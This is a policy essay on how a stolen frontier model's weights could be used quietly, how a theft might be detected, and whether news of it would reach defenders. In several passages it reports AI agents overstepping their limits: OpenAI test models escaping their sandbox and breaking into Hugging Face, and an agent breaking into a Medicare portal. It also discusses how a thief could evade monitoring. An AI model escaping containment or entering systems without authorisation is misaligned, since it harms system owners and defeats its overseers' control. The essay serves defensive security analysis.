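A thief that waits four months loses half its exploits. But all the danger remaining in the fourth month comes from secrecy, because defenders who knew of the theft would have just finished patching. The thief could also use some of the exploits to enter networks quietly in the first month. A later patch would close the way in but would not remove an intruder already inside.

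However, announcing the theft could prompt the thief to attack sooner. A thief who sees defenders doubling their pace knows its stock of exploits will be gone in four months, and may prefer to use them at once. It would then find 800 open flaws, twice as many as in month four if the theft had stayed secret. This risk is greatest when the thief already has a reason to attack, and small if the thief had been saving the exploits for a war it did not want to start.

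### British use of Enigma decrypts

British codebreakers in the Second World War had an advantage that depended on the enemy not knowing about it. From the spring of 1941 they read most of the enemy's ciphers, including many that Germany produced with its Enigma machine, and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Hinsley (1993), a historian who had worked with the codebreakers, said in a Cambridge talk titled *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that Germany could have made its ciphers safe, though not easily, if it had received any confirmation of its suspicions.

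The British therefore limited who could see Ultra and how they could use it. Liaison officers at field headquarters controlled its distribution. Before attacking a supply convoy they knew about from decrypts, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane where the ships' crews could see it, so that the enemy would blame the plane. Some people on the other side were suspicious anyway. The Germans held occasional enquiries, and the Italians warned them that Allied behaviour suggested someone was reading German ciphers, but the Germans dismissed the warnings.

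Despite this caution, the British used Ultra to do great damage. In the Atlantic, they used decrypts to steer convoys around German submarines. According to *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), the submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941, and 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year. Hinsley cites an estimate that the rerouting saved about 350 ships. Rerouting was an ideal use of secret information because a submarine captain who met no ships had little reason to be suspicious.

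The British also sank ships, which was much more conspicuous. Before and during their desert offensive of November 1941, losses among the supply ships sailing to Rommel's army in North Africa rose from 20% to 50%. But the information was not always enough. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete had full details of the German plan of attack and still lost the island, though the Germans suffered heavy losses.

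A later episode suggests how much Germany would have gained from knowing that the British were reading its codes. German submarines returned to the North Atlantic in the autumn of 1942 with a new Enigma key that the British could not read, and Allied losses on the convoy routes rose steeply. The British broke the key in December, and sinkings fell sharply until the end of February. The number of submarines was also changing, so not all of this was due to the codes, but changing the key was plainly an effective countermeasure, and Germany did not know it needed one.

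The Axis also benefited from a secret theft that resembles the copying of weights. In September 1941, Italian spies copied details of an American military code at the US embassy in Rome and returned the originals. From January to June 1942, the Germans read the messages of the American military attaché in Cairo. In those months Rommel drove the British back to Gazala in Libya and then defeated them there. Hinsley lists other reasons for his success, including stronger German air power and the loss of the British ability to read the German army's Enigma.

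The British had more to lose from exposure than a thief of weights would. A new cipher could have ended their advantage within days, whereas a developer cannot change the stolen copy. A weight thief would therefore probably be less cautious than the British, whose caution still allowed major operations.

### American exploits in Chinese hands

Two Chinese hacking groups used exploits linked to the NSA before the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tools in April 2017. Security researchers call the exploits' American makers the Equation Group and generally believe they were an NSA unit. Neither case involves an AI model, but each shows what a state-linked group did with a powerful tool that others did not know it had.

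Symantec's *Buckeye* traces the first case to 31 March 2016, when a group called Buckeye or APT3 attacked a target in Hong Kong. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. It used its own tool, which exploited two then unknown flaws in Windows, to install a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor. Microsoft fixed one flaw in March 2017, almost a year after the first known attack, and the other in March 2019, six months after Symantec reported it.

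The group probably reconstructed the NSA's exploits rather than stealing them. *UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019) reports fixed values in the group's code that looked copied from recorded network traffic. The group also found a second zero-day, which it would not have needed if it had had the NSA's own exploits. Lechtik and Grossman, who worked at the security firm Check Point, think the Americans probably attacked a machine that the group was monitoring. Symantec also considered this the most likely explanation, but could not rule out that the group got the exploits from a badly secured server or an insider.

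In the second case, the group APT31 had the actual files. Itkin and Cohen (2021), in *The Story of Jian*, also from Check Point, compared APT31's exploit, which they named Jian, with an Equation Group exploit from 2013. Both contained the same meaningless pair of characters. Jian also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The American developers had included that code because they also used it in another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. The Chinese developers had evidently copied it without understanding why it was there.

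APT31 made its copy, Jian, in 2014 and was using it by 2015. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017 after the defence company Lockheed Martin caught the exploit, which suggests that one target was American. How APT31 obtained the files is unknown. Itkin and Cohen think it could have captured them during an American attack on a Chinese target or on another network it was watching, or could have stolen them from the Equation Group's servers. Only the last would be theft in the ordinary sense. Nobody outside the groups involved seems to have known that Jian was a copy until 2021, about seven years after APT31 made it.

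Symantec's timeline lists only three attacks in the 13 months before the Shadow Brokers' release, all apparently for espionage. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers within a month of the release. These numbers are some evidence that a secret holder does less damage in total, but researchers can count only the attacks they find, and a careful intruder's attacks are harder to find. The number of computers hit also does not measure what a spy took from them.

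Buckeye's tool appeared in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam between June and September 2017, soon after the release. A group might well use a tool more freely once thousands of other people could be responsible, but six known attacks are too few to prove that this happened. Someone was still using the tool in September 2018, more than a year after Buckeye seemed to have stopped work. Symantec does not know who it was, and suggests that Buckeye may have passed the tool on.

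### Which threats secrecy makes worse

Secrecy can make a single holder more harmful, but open diffusion can still do more harm in total because it creates so many holders. Which matters more depends on the threat a defender is preparing for.

| Threat | Harm that secrecy adds | Harm that open diffusion adds |
|---|---|---|
| State espionage | Large, for the networks the thief chooses | Moderate, as more states gain the model |
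| Sabotage prepared for a crisis | Large, if the attacker waits | Moderate, because defenders can prepare |
| Mass crime | Small, unless the thief shares the model or steals money | Large |
| Terrorism | Small, unless the copy gets out | Large |

A thief can do serious harm without attacking many ministries, because spies benefit from secrecy for as long as they remain inside a network. A foreign ministry that knew an adversary had a model like Mythos could search its systems for intruders and move its most sensitive work off them. If it didn't know, spies could keep reading its documents for months, as happened to victims of the SolarWinds attack.

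Patience benefits an attacker most when it is preparing sabotage for a crisis. A state that wants to cut off a rival's electricity in a war has little to gain from doing so in peacetime. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential targets against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low, since an attacker may be saving its best resources. Because the lead that stolen weights provide lasts only months, such a state would have to use them early to find flaws and gain access, and then keep that access hidden until the crisis. News of the theft would help defenders most in the same period that the state most needs to avoid attention.

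Secret theft does less harm than an open release when it comes to mass crime. A ransomware gang gains from every victim, so it has no reason to hold back a good exploit. An open release gives the gang the model, whereas a theft that leaves the model with one foreign intelligence service does not. An exception is a government that steals money to fund itself. Like a criminal gang, it gains from every attack, so it would probably use the model widely, and the number of attacks might then reveal that it has the model.

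Terrorists would also gain far more from an open release than from a secret theft by a state. They are unlikely to be able to steal closely guarded weights, and a state would take a great risk by giving them a copy, since it could not control what they did with it. Publishing a model that could help with biological attacks would give it to people who lack the training a state's scientists already have. How soon defences such as screening DNA orders are needed therefore depends more on when an equally capable open model will appear than on whether a state has secretly stolen one.

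## How a theft of weights might be noticed

A state that steals weights for spying or sabotage gains most while nobody knows what it has. The developer has the best chance of noticing the theft, because its systems can record the copying as it happens. Once the copying is done, someone has to infer the theft from what the thief does with the model, or hear of it from a source on the thief's side. The table lists the possible signs roughly in the order they could appear.

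| Sign | What it needs | When it could first work |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual request to read the weights | Few copies, complete logs and someone who checks the alerts | During the copying |
| A large outgoing transfer | A limit on outgoing data, set close to normal traffic | During the copying |
| Someone opens a decoy file | A decoy that the thief can't tell from the real weights | Before or during the copying |
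| An employee's odd behaviour | Managers, security staff and investigators who compare notes | Sometimes before the copying, often long after |
| A suspect model responds to a secret phrase | A chance to query the model | When the thief lets outsiders use it |
| An attack that resembles the model's work | A victim that notices the attack and keeps records | At the first careless attack |
| Unexplained heavy computing | A view of the machines that run the model | Days or weeks after the theft |
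| A spy's report or an intercepted message | A source close to the thief | At any time, or never |

### At the developer

The usual framework for protecting weights comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. The report defines five levels of security, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker. Several of its most urgent recommendations would also help a developer notice a theft: keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and setting up programmes to detect insider threats.

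Keeping the copies together makes a theft easier to notice, because a log is useful only if somebody can tell a suspicious entry from a normal one. A company with millions of customers loads the weights onto its own machines all day, and if researchers also keep copies on dozens of other systems, one more copy looks like ordinary work. When only a handful of machines should ever read the file, a request from any other machine is reason to investigate immediately.

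Weights are easier to watch than the research methods behind them, because a thief has to copy them from somewhere. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, that knowledge of these methods is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation.

#### Limits on outgoing data

RAND also notes that the size of the leading models makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. The answers sent to customers are mostly text, which takes up little space, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. If those servers could send out only 10 gigabytes a day without special permission (an invented figure), a 1.5-terabyte file, the size of GLM-5.2's weights, would take 150 days to copy out. A smaller copy would be harder to notice by data volume alone.

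Anthropic announced early limits of this kind in May 2025, together with a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It expected to tighten the limits until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. It did not claim that its measures would stop the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

A failure at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt that developers watch their outgoing traffic closely. According to Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models when they found a way out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not notice the activity at first and took weeks to bring it under control, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *واشنطن تخشى سرقة الصين نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركية*. OpenAI (2026) later said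 that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, were helping to check its understanding of what the models had done inside its own network. It also tightened its infrastructure controls, accepting that this would slow its research.

OpenAI may guard the system that stores its weights better than the test environment. But the missed attack on another company was conspicuous, and a careful thief would try to avoid doing anything so unusual.

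#### Decoys

A decoy is a file that looks valuable but that nobody needs for their work, so anyone who opens it is probably an intruder. Opening it can raise an alarm within seconds, and few of these alarms are false. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, traced a 75-cent accounting error to an intruder. He then made up decoy files about missile defence. The intruder, who had been selling what he found to the KGB, spent so long reading them that telephone engineers could trace his connection to Hanover in West Germany.

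No AI developer appears to have described catching a thief with decoy weights. Decoys also work much better against outsiders than against employees, who usually know which file the company's servers load.

#### Insiders

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, according to the US indictment. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500, and Google's monitoring had not caught him. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train and run AI models, but did not contain model weights.

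In December 2023 Google detected new uploads Ding had made while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. Its staff then searched his earlier network activity and found uploads that had begun about 19 months earlier. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

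The early uploads were recorded, but nobody had a reason to look at the record. The crucial clue was Ding's appearance at an investor conference, which no access log would have shown. Limits on outgoing data might have exposed a similar theft of weights sooner, because weights are far larger than 500 documents. But an employee with permission to handle the weights would not trigger an alert just by opening them.

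In 2024, RAND researchers judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. A developer may still detect a theft that it fails to prevent, but an intruder with enough control over its network can often delete or falsify the logs.

### After the copy has left

#### Fingerprints and watermarks

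The secret phrase Banerjee described for identifying a stolen model is a kind of fingerprint. Xu and colleagues tested the idea in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) by planting responses to such phrases in 11 models. The models otherwise behaved normally, and they still gave the planted responses after some kinds of further training.

People may quickly identify a stolen or leaked model when it is public. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared online, and users noticed that it resembled one from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said that an employee of an early-access customer had released a watermarked copy of an old model.

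These methods fail against a thief who never gives outsiders access to the model. If a state runs its copy in a closed data centre, the developer cannot enter the secret phrase. The fingerprint would help only if the copy leaked, the thief sold access to it, or a spy managed to send it a question.

A thief can avoid some text watermarks by running the stolen weights with different software. Google's SynthID, for example, marks text by slightly changing how a model's next word is chosen. The program that runs the model makes this change, so the mark isn't in the weights. A developer could try to train a mark into the weights, but investigators would still need enough of the thief's text to find it, and a state that uses the model to look for software flaws may never publish any.

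#### Traces in attacks

A victim can sometimes tell that an AI model carried out an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an entire intrusion, which the company had detected and analysed that week, largely with its own AI tools. The disclosure did not say whose system it was. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July, after the two companies had worked on the case together for a day.

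Others have found traces by searching public records. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI, searched the internet for signs of agents behaving abnormally, and OpenAI confirmed several cases Transluce found. In one later case, Portugal's web archive recorded 899 requests to the search service of Canada's national library, including some crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to break in. The researchers thought the behaviour resembled that of OpenAI's agents but could not confirm the connection, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

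A resemblance between an attacker's output and that of a developer's model does not by itself show that the model was stolen. The developer would also have to search its records for a customer who made the same requests at the same time. If it found none, the attacker might be using a stolen copy. But the attacker might instead be using a model trained on the developer's outputs, which could produce similar output, or a service for which the developer keeps no record of the content.

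In principle this method could work within days of the first attack. The Hugging Face case moved fast because the victim noticed the intrusion and the developer cooperated. The agents that Transluce found also left traces that outsiders could see. But a state that does most of its work on its own machines could avoid such traces by having human hackers carry out the final intrusion.

#### Computing and intelligence

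People notice stolen computing power when they have to pay for it. In *llmjacking*, criminals take over a company's access to AI models and resell it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's investigators have seen this add more than $100,000 to a victim's bill in a day. Some victims still lost up to $1 million before they cut off access.

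A thief who runs a stolen model on rented chips might be noticed in a similar way, but only if the cloud company can tell what the chips are doing. A government with its own data centre doesn't need a cloud company. Satellite pictures or electricity records might show that the site is busy, but running a stolen model looks much the same from outside as running an open one.

An intelligence agency might learn of the theft from a spy or an intercepted message. This can expose even a thief who makes no technical mistakes, but nobody can predict when it will happen, and it can come years after the theft. American codebreakers identified Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy in 1949, from Soviet messages sent five years earlier, when he was still working on the bomb. By then the Soviet programme had used what he supplied.

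A rival's unexpected progress is a weaker clue. If a company that seemed six months behind suddenly releases a model as good as the leader's, it may have stolen the weights. But it may instead have copied the leader's outputs, stolen its research methods, hired the right researcher or had a good idea.

### Losses that came to light late

The clearest official account of an undetected loss is the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which concluded that an employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools in the spring of 2016. The CIA did not realise this for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced on 7 March 2017 that it had obtained the collection, which it called Vault 7. Had the employee given the tools to a hostile state that kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

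The tools came from a development network that did not monitor what users did or keep a robust record of activity on its servers. Users shared administrators' passwords, and there were no effective controls on what they copied onto removable drives. All this complied with the agency's rules at the time. The task force added that the agency would be just as unlikely to notice a silent theft of most of the data on similar systems.

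Even after the announcement, investigators could not establish what had been taken. They put the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the size of the weights of a model like GLM-5.2 would fall well inside that range. An owner with poor logs therefore misses the theft and then can't tell defenders what the thief has.

The investigation also offers slight evidence that large files are harder to steal. The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. One reason was that the folder held several terabytes and was harder to export. But it was also better protected than the rest, so its size may not have been what protected it.

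A leading AI developer in 2026 probably watches its most valuable files more closely than this office of the CIA did in 2016, though the CIA had more reason than most organisations to expect spies. The CIA's own assessment reached the public through Senator Wyden, who obtained a redacted extract from the Justice Department after lawyers had used it as evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

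#### How long intruders stay

Security industry figures suggest that victims now learn of intrusions much sooner than they used to, partly because some criminals announce themselves. In the cases that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2024, the median intruder had been inside the network for 11 days before anyone noticed, down from 416 days in 2011. The 2024 median was 5 days when the first notice came from the attacker, usually in a ransom demand, and 26 days when it came from another outsider, such as the police. In 57% of cases the victim first heard of the intrusion from someone outside.

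In September 2025 Mandiant and Google described a spying campaign in which suspected Chinese hackers went unnoticed inside American law firms and technology companies for an average of 393 days. By the time of the investigation, many victims had deleted their logs from the time of the break-in, so investigators could not see how the hackers got in.

All these figures cover only the intrusions that somebody found. Suppose hackers break into 100 networks, and the owners eventually discover 40 of the intrusions, half of them within 11 days. The published median would be 11 days, even though owners found only 20 of the 100 intrusions that quickly and never found 60. Nobody knows the true proportion of intrusions that go undiscovered. The published figures can show that defenders are getting faster at finding the intrusions they do find, but not how many they miss.

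A thief who copies weights may also not need to stay in the network long. If the theft is complete after a week, finding the intruder in the second week is too late to prevent it. The discovery can still reveal the theft, provided that investigators can work out what the intruder took.

### How little silence proves

If nobody has raised an alarm, how likely is it that nobody has stolen the weights? As with a lack of misuse reports, the answer depends on how likely an alarm would have been. Let p be the chance of a theft before considering the silence, and d the chance that someone would have detected it by now. After hearing nothing, the chance that a theft has happened is

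p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that p is 20%. If someone would detect a theft half the time, the chance falls to 0.10/0.90, or about 11%.

| Chance of detecting a theft | Chance of a theft after no alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 18% |
| 50% | about 11% |
| 90% | about 2% |

All these inputs are illustrative, and the calculation ignores false alarms. In practice, false alarms would lower d, because staff who see many of them may dismiss a real alarm.

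The absence of any detected theft is good evidence that none happened only if monitoring is strong. If monitoring is weak, an official who has heard of no theft should be nearly as worried as before. Outsiders, and perhaps the developer too, don't know how strong the monitoring is. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a theft occurred and thinks the chance of detecting one is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If no theft is detected, the chance that one occurred falls to about 11%, the same as if the chance of detection were known to be 50%. But if a theft did go unnoticed, the odds are nine to one that the monitoring was weak, so people are likely to be trusting the logs more than they should.

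Defenders also learn little from a few months without signs of theft. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a thief took the weights on the day the model was finished, which was the only opportunity, and that each later month brings a 10% chance of discovering such a theft. After three months without a discovery, the chance that the weights were stolen is still about 15%. After a year it is about 7%, but by then rivals may well have published an equally capable model. In the earlier example of the 800 unfixed flaws, about half the harm from secrecy built up in the first ten weeks. Discovery after a year, as in the Vault 7 case, or after 19 months, as in Ding's, would have come too late to prevent any of that half.

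Using several methods of detection makes a theft more likely to be noticed. If logs, checks on staff and intelligence sources each had an independent 30% chance of revealing a theft, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time. The actual chance would be lower, because a thief skilled enough to defeat one method is likely to defeat others. For example, a state that can enter the developer's network without setting off an alert will probably also run the model where nobody can see it.

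### The public record

Few cases of weight theft are publicly known, according to Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The article covers letters that the American congressman Ro Khanna sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of September 2026. Khanna asked them to tell him of any known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and how they guarded against it. None immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

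Two years earlier, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, Meta's LLaMA, and arguably a second, a Mistral model. Someone posted LLaMA online in March 2023 after Meta had given it to selected researchers. In both cases, the public learned of the loss because someone published the weights. A thief who kept a private copy would not add to this count, so it can't be used to estimate how often such thefts happen.

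In a newer case, Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' models. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company reported in an update on 9 November, after an outside investigation, that the intruder had also reached incomplete model weights in a limited number of accounts. Customers therefore learned that weights were involved about a month after the company discovered the intrusion.

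The intruder also used valid credentials to read Uber's data without setting off Uber's alerts. A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks AI's development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said it involved tens of thousands of files. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion the same day, after the intruder had run an unauthorised job on those machines.

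Fireworks, a hosting company, attributes the attacks to criminals who wanted to resell access to AI models. There is no public sign that the intruder obtained a working copy of a leading closed model. The case is better evidence about how investigations go than about theft by states. Even after noticing an intruder, a company may need weeks to find out whether any weights were stolen.

Congress has published little more on weight theft. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a report on Chinese AI models on 20 November. Its five main findings concern the spread and risks of Chinese open-weight models and the copying of American models' capabilities, and none is mainly about stolen weights. The report has a classified annex, so readers of the published part can't tell whether officials know of other cases.

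The record may be short partly because few thefts have happened. Distillation gives rivals some of the same benefit with less risk, and open models are only months behind. Other attempts may have failed, as did those of the Russian-speaking group that targeted an unreleased Claude model.

A lack of public reports is even weaker evidence against a theft than a lack of detections inside the company, because the public learns of a theft only if someone both detects it and discloses it. Suppose again that the chance of a theft is 20%, that the developer would detect a theft half the time, and that the public would hear of 40% of detected thefts. The developer's staff, having detected nothing, should then put the chance of a theft at about 11%, while a hospital that has read of no theft in the news should put it at about 17%.

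The answers to Khanna's questions could improve on these guesses, especially if the companies said how long each intruder had gone unnoticed. A developer that had found ten intruders, each within hours, would have some reason to trust its logs, but one that had taken a year to find an intruder would have to consider that others might still be in its systems.

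## Whether news of a theft would reach defenders

When a developer discovers that someone has copied its weights, the hospitals and water companies that depend on the defensive window do not yet know. The news has to pass from the developer's security team to its management, then to the government, then to the makers of widely used software, and finally to the organisations that must install the patches. If each of these four steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the news would reach the last group only about 41% of the time. Each step also adds delay, even when the news gets through.

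### What can hold the news back

The security team may not be sure what it has found, and an analyst with one strange log entry may want more evidence before telling the chief executive that the company has lost its most valuable property. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for lawyers, warns that an attack on a company's AI systems may leave no reliable records, and that contracts with AI suppliers may not require the suppliers to help investigate. Many of its examples involve tampering with a model, which is harder to prove than copying a file, but Fireworks AI still took about a month to report that an intruder had reached model weights.

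Managers have other reasons to wait. An announcement could bring lawsuits, lower the share price or spoil a deal with investors, and lawyers may want to check every fact before the company admits anything. Silence is risky too, because if the theft comes out later, people will ask who knew. But the thieves may take nothing that belongs to a customer, in which case no one outside the company has an obvious right to be told.

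Government officials may also want to keep the theft secret. Police may prefer not to alert the thief while they trace the connection. An intelligence agency that learned of the theft from an intercepted message could lose its source if it issued a warning with details that only the intercept could have supplied. The British sent out reconnaissance planes to give the enemy another explanation for how they had found its convoys. An agency could similarly attribute its warning to a routine check of the developer's logs, but it would need the developer's cooperation.

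Software makers could hear of the theft in confidence and repair their products faster. Their customers would see only another patch, as Microsoft's customers did in March 2017 after the NSA warned the company. A warning would also help rival developers, because the thief may try the same method on them, but antitrust law limits how competitors may cooperate. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading companies are asking Congress for legal protection to work together against Chinese theft and distillation. A short warning about an intruder's methods probably carries little antitrust risk, though a cautious lawyer might delay it.

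### The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that executives told the board, and told all staff at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024), the company had decided the hacker was one person with no known link to a foreign government, and therefore no threat to national security. The New York Times revealed the intrusion on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting.

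The hacker did not reach the systems that hold OpenAI's models, so the silence probably did little harm to outside defenders. But a company could use the same reasoning to keep a theft of weights secret, since weights can be copied without touching any customer's data. Whether the FBI heard of the intrusion depended on OpenAI's judgement about who the hacker was. That is hard to establish early on, and an intelligence service that wanted to keep a theft quiet would try to look like a lone criminal.

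### The Medicare breach

The best-documented delay in news reaching defenders comes from Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had not intended this. Nobody stole any weights, but the case resembles a theft in that an AI company knew of a danger that others had to deal with. The dates below come mostly from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

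| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
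| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The Australian public hears of it | 97 |

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. It found out by reviewing billions of test and training runs, then waited another 29 days before disclosing it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better "to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In the earlier example of the 800 unfixed flaws, a one-month delay immediately after a theft adds 375 flaw-months of exposure.

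The government lost time too. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, staff spent two days checking whether the flaw was real. They rated the incident's impact as low. By 18 September ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might publish the story first, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. When a minister's representative suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute, one reason given was that "we will get asked when they were advised".

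Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also cover why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It has also promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It can notify them because it has records of which systems the agents entered. After a theft of weights, the developer has no list of whom to notify, since the thief may not have chosen any targets yet.

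### What the law requires

Reporting laws could take some of these decisions away from the company. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all have reporting rules that mention model weights. But the two American laws do not require a developer to report a theft that has hurt nobody.

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to weights, or copying of them, but only when it "results in death or bodily injury". The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, but none of these covers a quiet theft by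 a foreign state. A stricter 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if it already counts as a critical safety incident, so the theft of a very dangerous model may not trigger it.

The same law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that kept praising its security after a theft might violate that ban, but one that said nothing probably would not.

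New York's original RAISE Act was broader. The text published by the New York State Senate counted theft of weights as a "safety incident" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state's homeland security division, according to the National Law Review. The governor signed that version in December 2025, but an amendment introduced the next month replaced the definition with California's wording.

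The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline and requires large developers to report to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Those that fail to report can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

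The European code goes further, though companies choose whether to sign it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. Such breaches include exfiltration of weights, which the code defines to include access or transfer by an unauthorised person. The duty to report applies even if nobody has been injured, and a reasonably likely suspicion is enough. The first report must include any action the company recommends to the authorities, so a developer could use it to ask them to warn hospitals.

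This duty may not hold in practice. The EU's AI Act has its own definition of a serious incident, and the Act's definitions prevail over the code's. A company could argue that a theft without victims does not meet that definition. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

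| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | No | No | Yes, on the code's wording, if it has signed |
| Who receives a report? | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| How soon? | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Five days for stolen weights |
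| Who else may hear? | Other state bodies and the federal government, if officials choose; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Other government bodies, if officials choose; a yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply |

None of these reporting rules requires the regulator to warn a software maker or a hospital. California's officials must also strongly consider trade secrets and national security before they pass on a report. Even if a developer reports a theft on time, the regulator might not tell defenders. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement.

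Representative Khanna's letters also cover attempts that have hurt nobody, which the two state laws do not. But nobody is required to answer a letter from one congressman, and replies that arrive months after an attempt will be too late to warn anyone.

### What defenders and developers can do with the news

The breaches at Fireworks AI show how quickly an organisation can act once it hears of one. Greig reports that Notion, a workplace software company that used Fireworks to run AI models, heard of the incident on 2 November 2026. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it kept there. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that attackers might have reached customer data. Notion began another investigation, switched off the feature involved and stopped running open-weight models through Fireworks.

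The first notice reached Notion 27 days after Fireworks discovered the first intrusion and nine days after the second. The notice was useful because it named a supplier that Notion could cut off. A water company that hears of stolen weights has no such supplier to cut off, so it needs to know which of its systems are most exposed and what to do about them.

The developer can supply some of these details. After a theft, it becomes riskier to hold back the model's findings until people have checked them, so the developer could immediately send out the findings about the most exposed software, marked as unchecked. This would suit companies with paid security staff better than overloaded volunteers.

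A theft also strengthens the case for giving more defenders access to the model. The developer restricted access to keep the model from attackers, but the thief now has it, while the small company that makes a hospital's scheduling software may still be waiting. However, criminals don't have the model, and wider access could help them get it. For example, if the developer admitted another 1,000 organisations and criminals hijacked 1% of their accounts, criminals would control ten accounts, at least until the developer noticed. These numbers are hypothetical.

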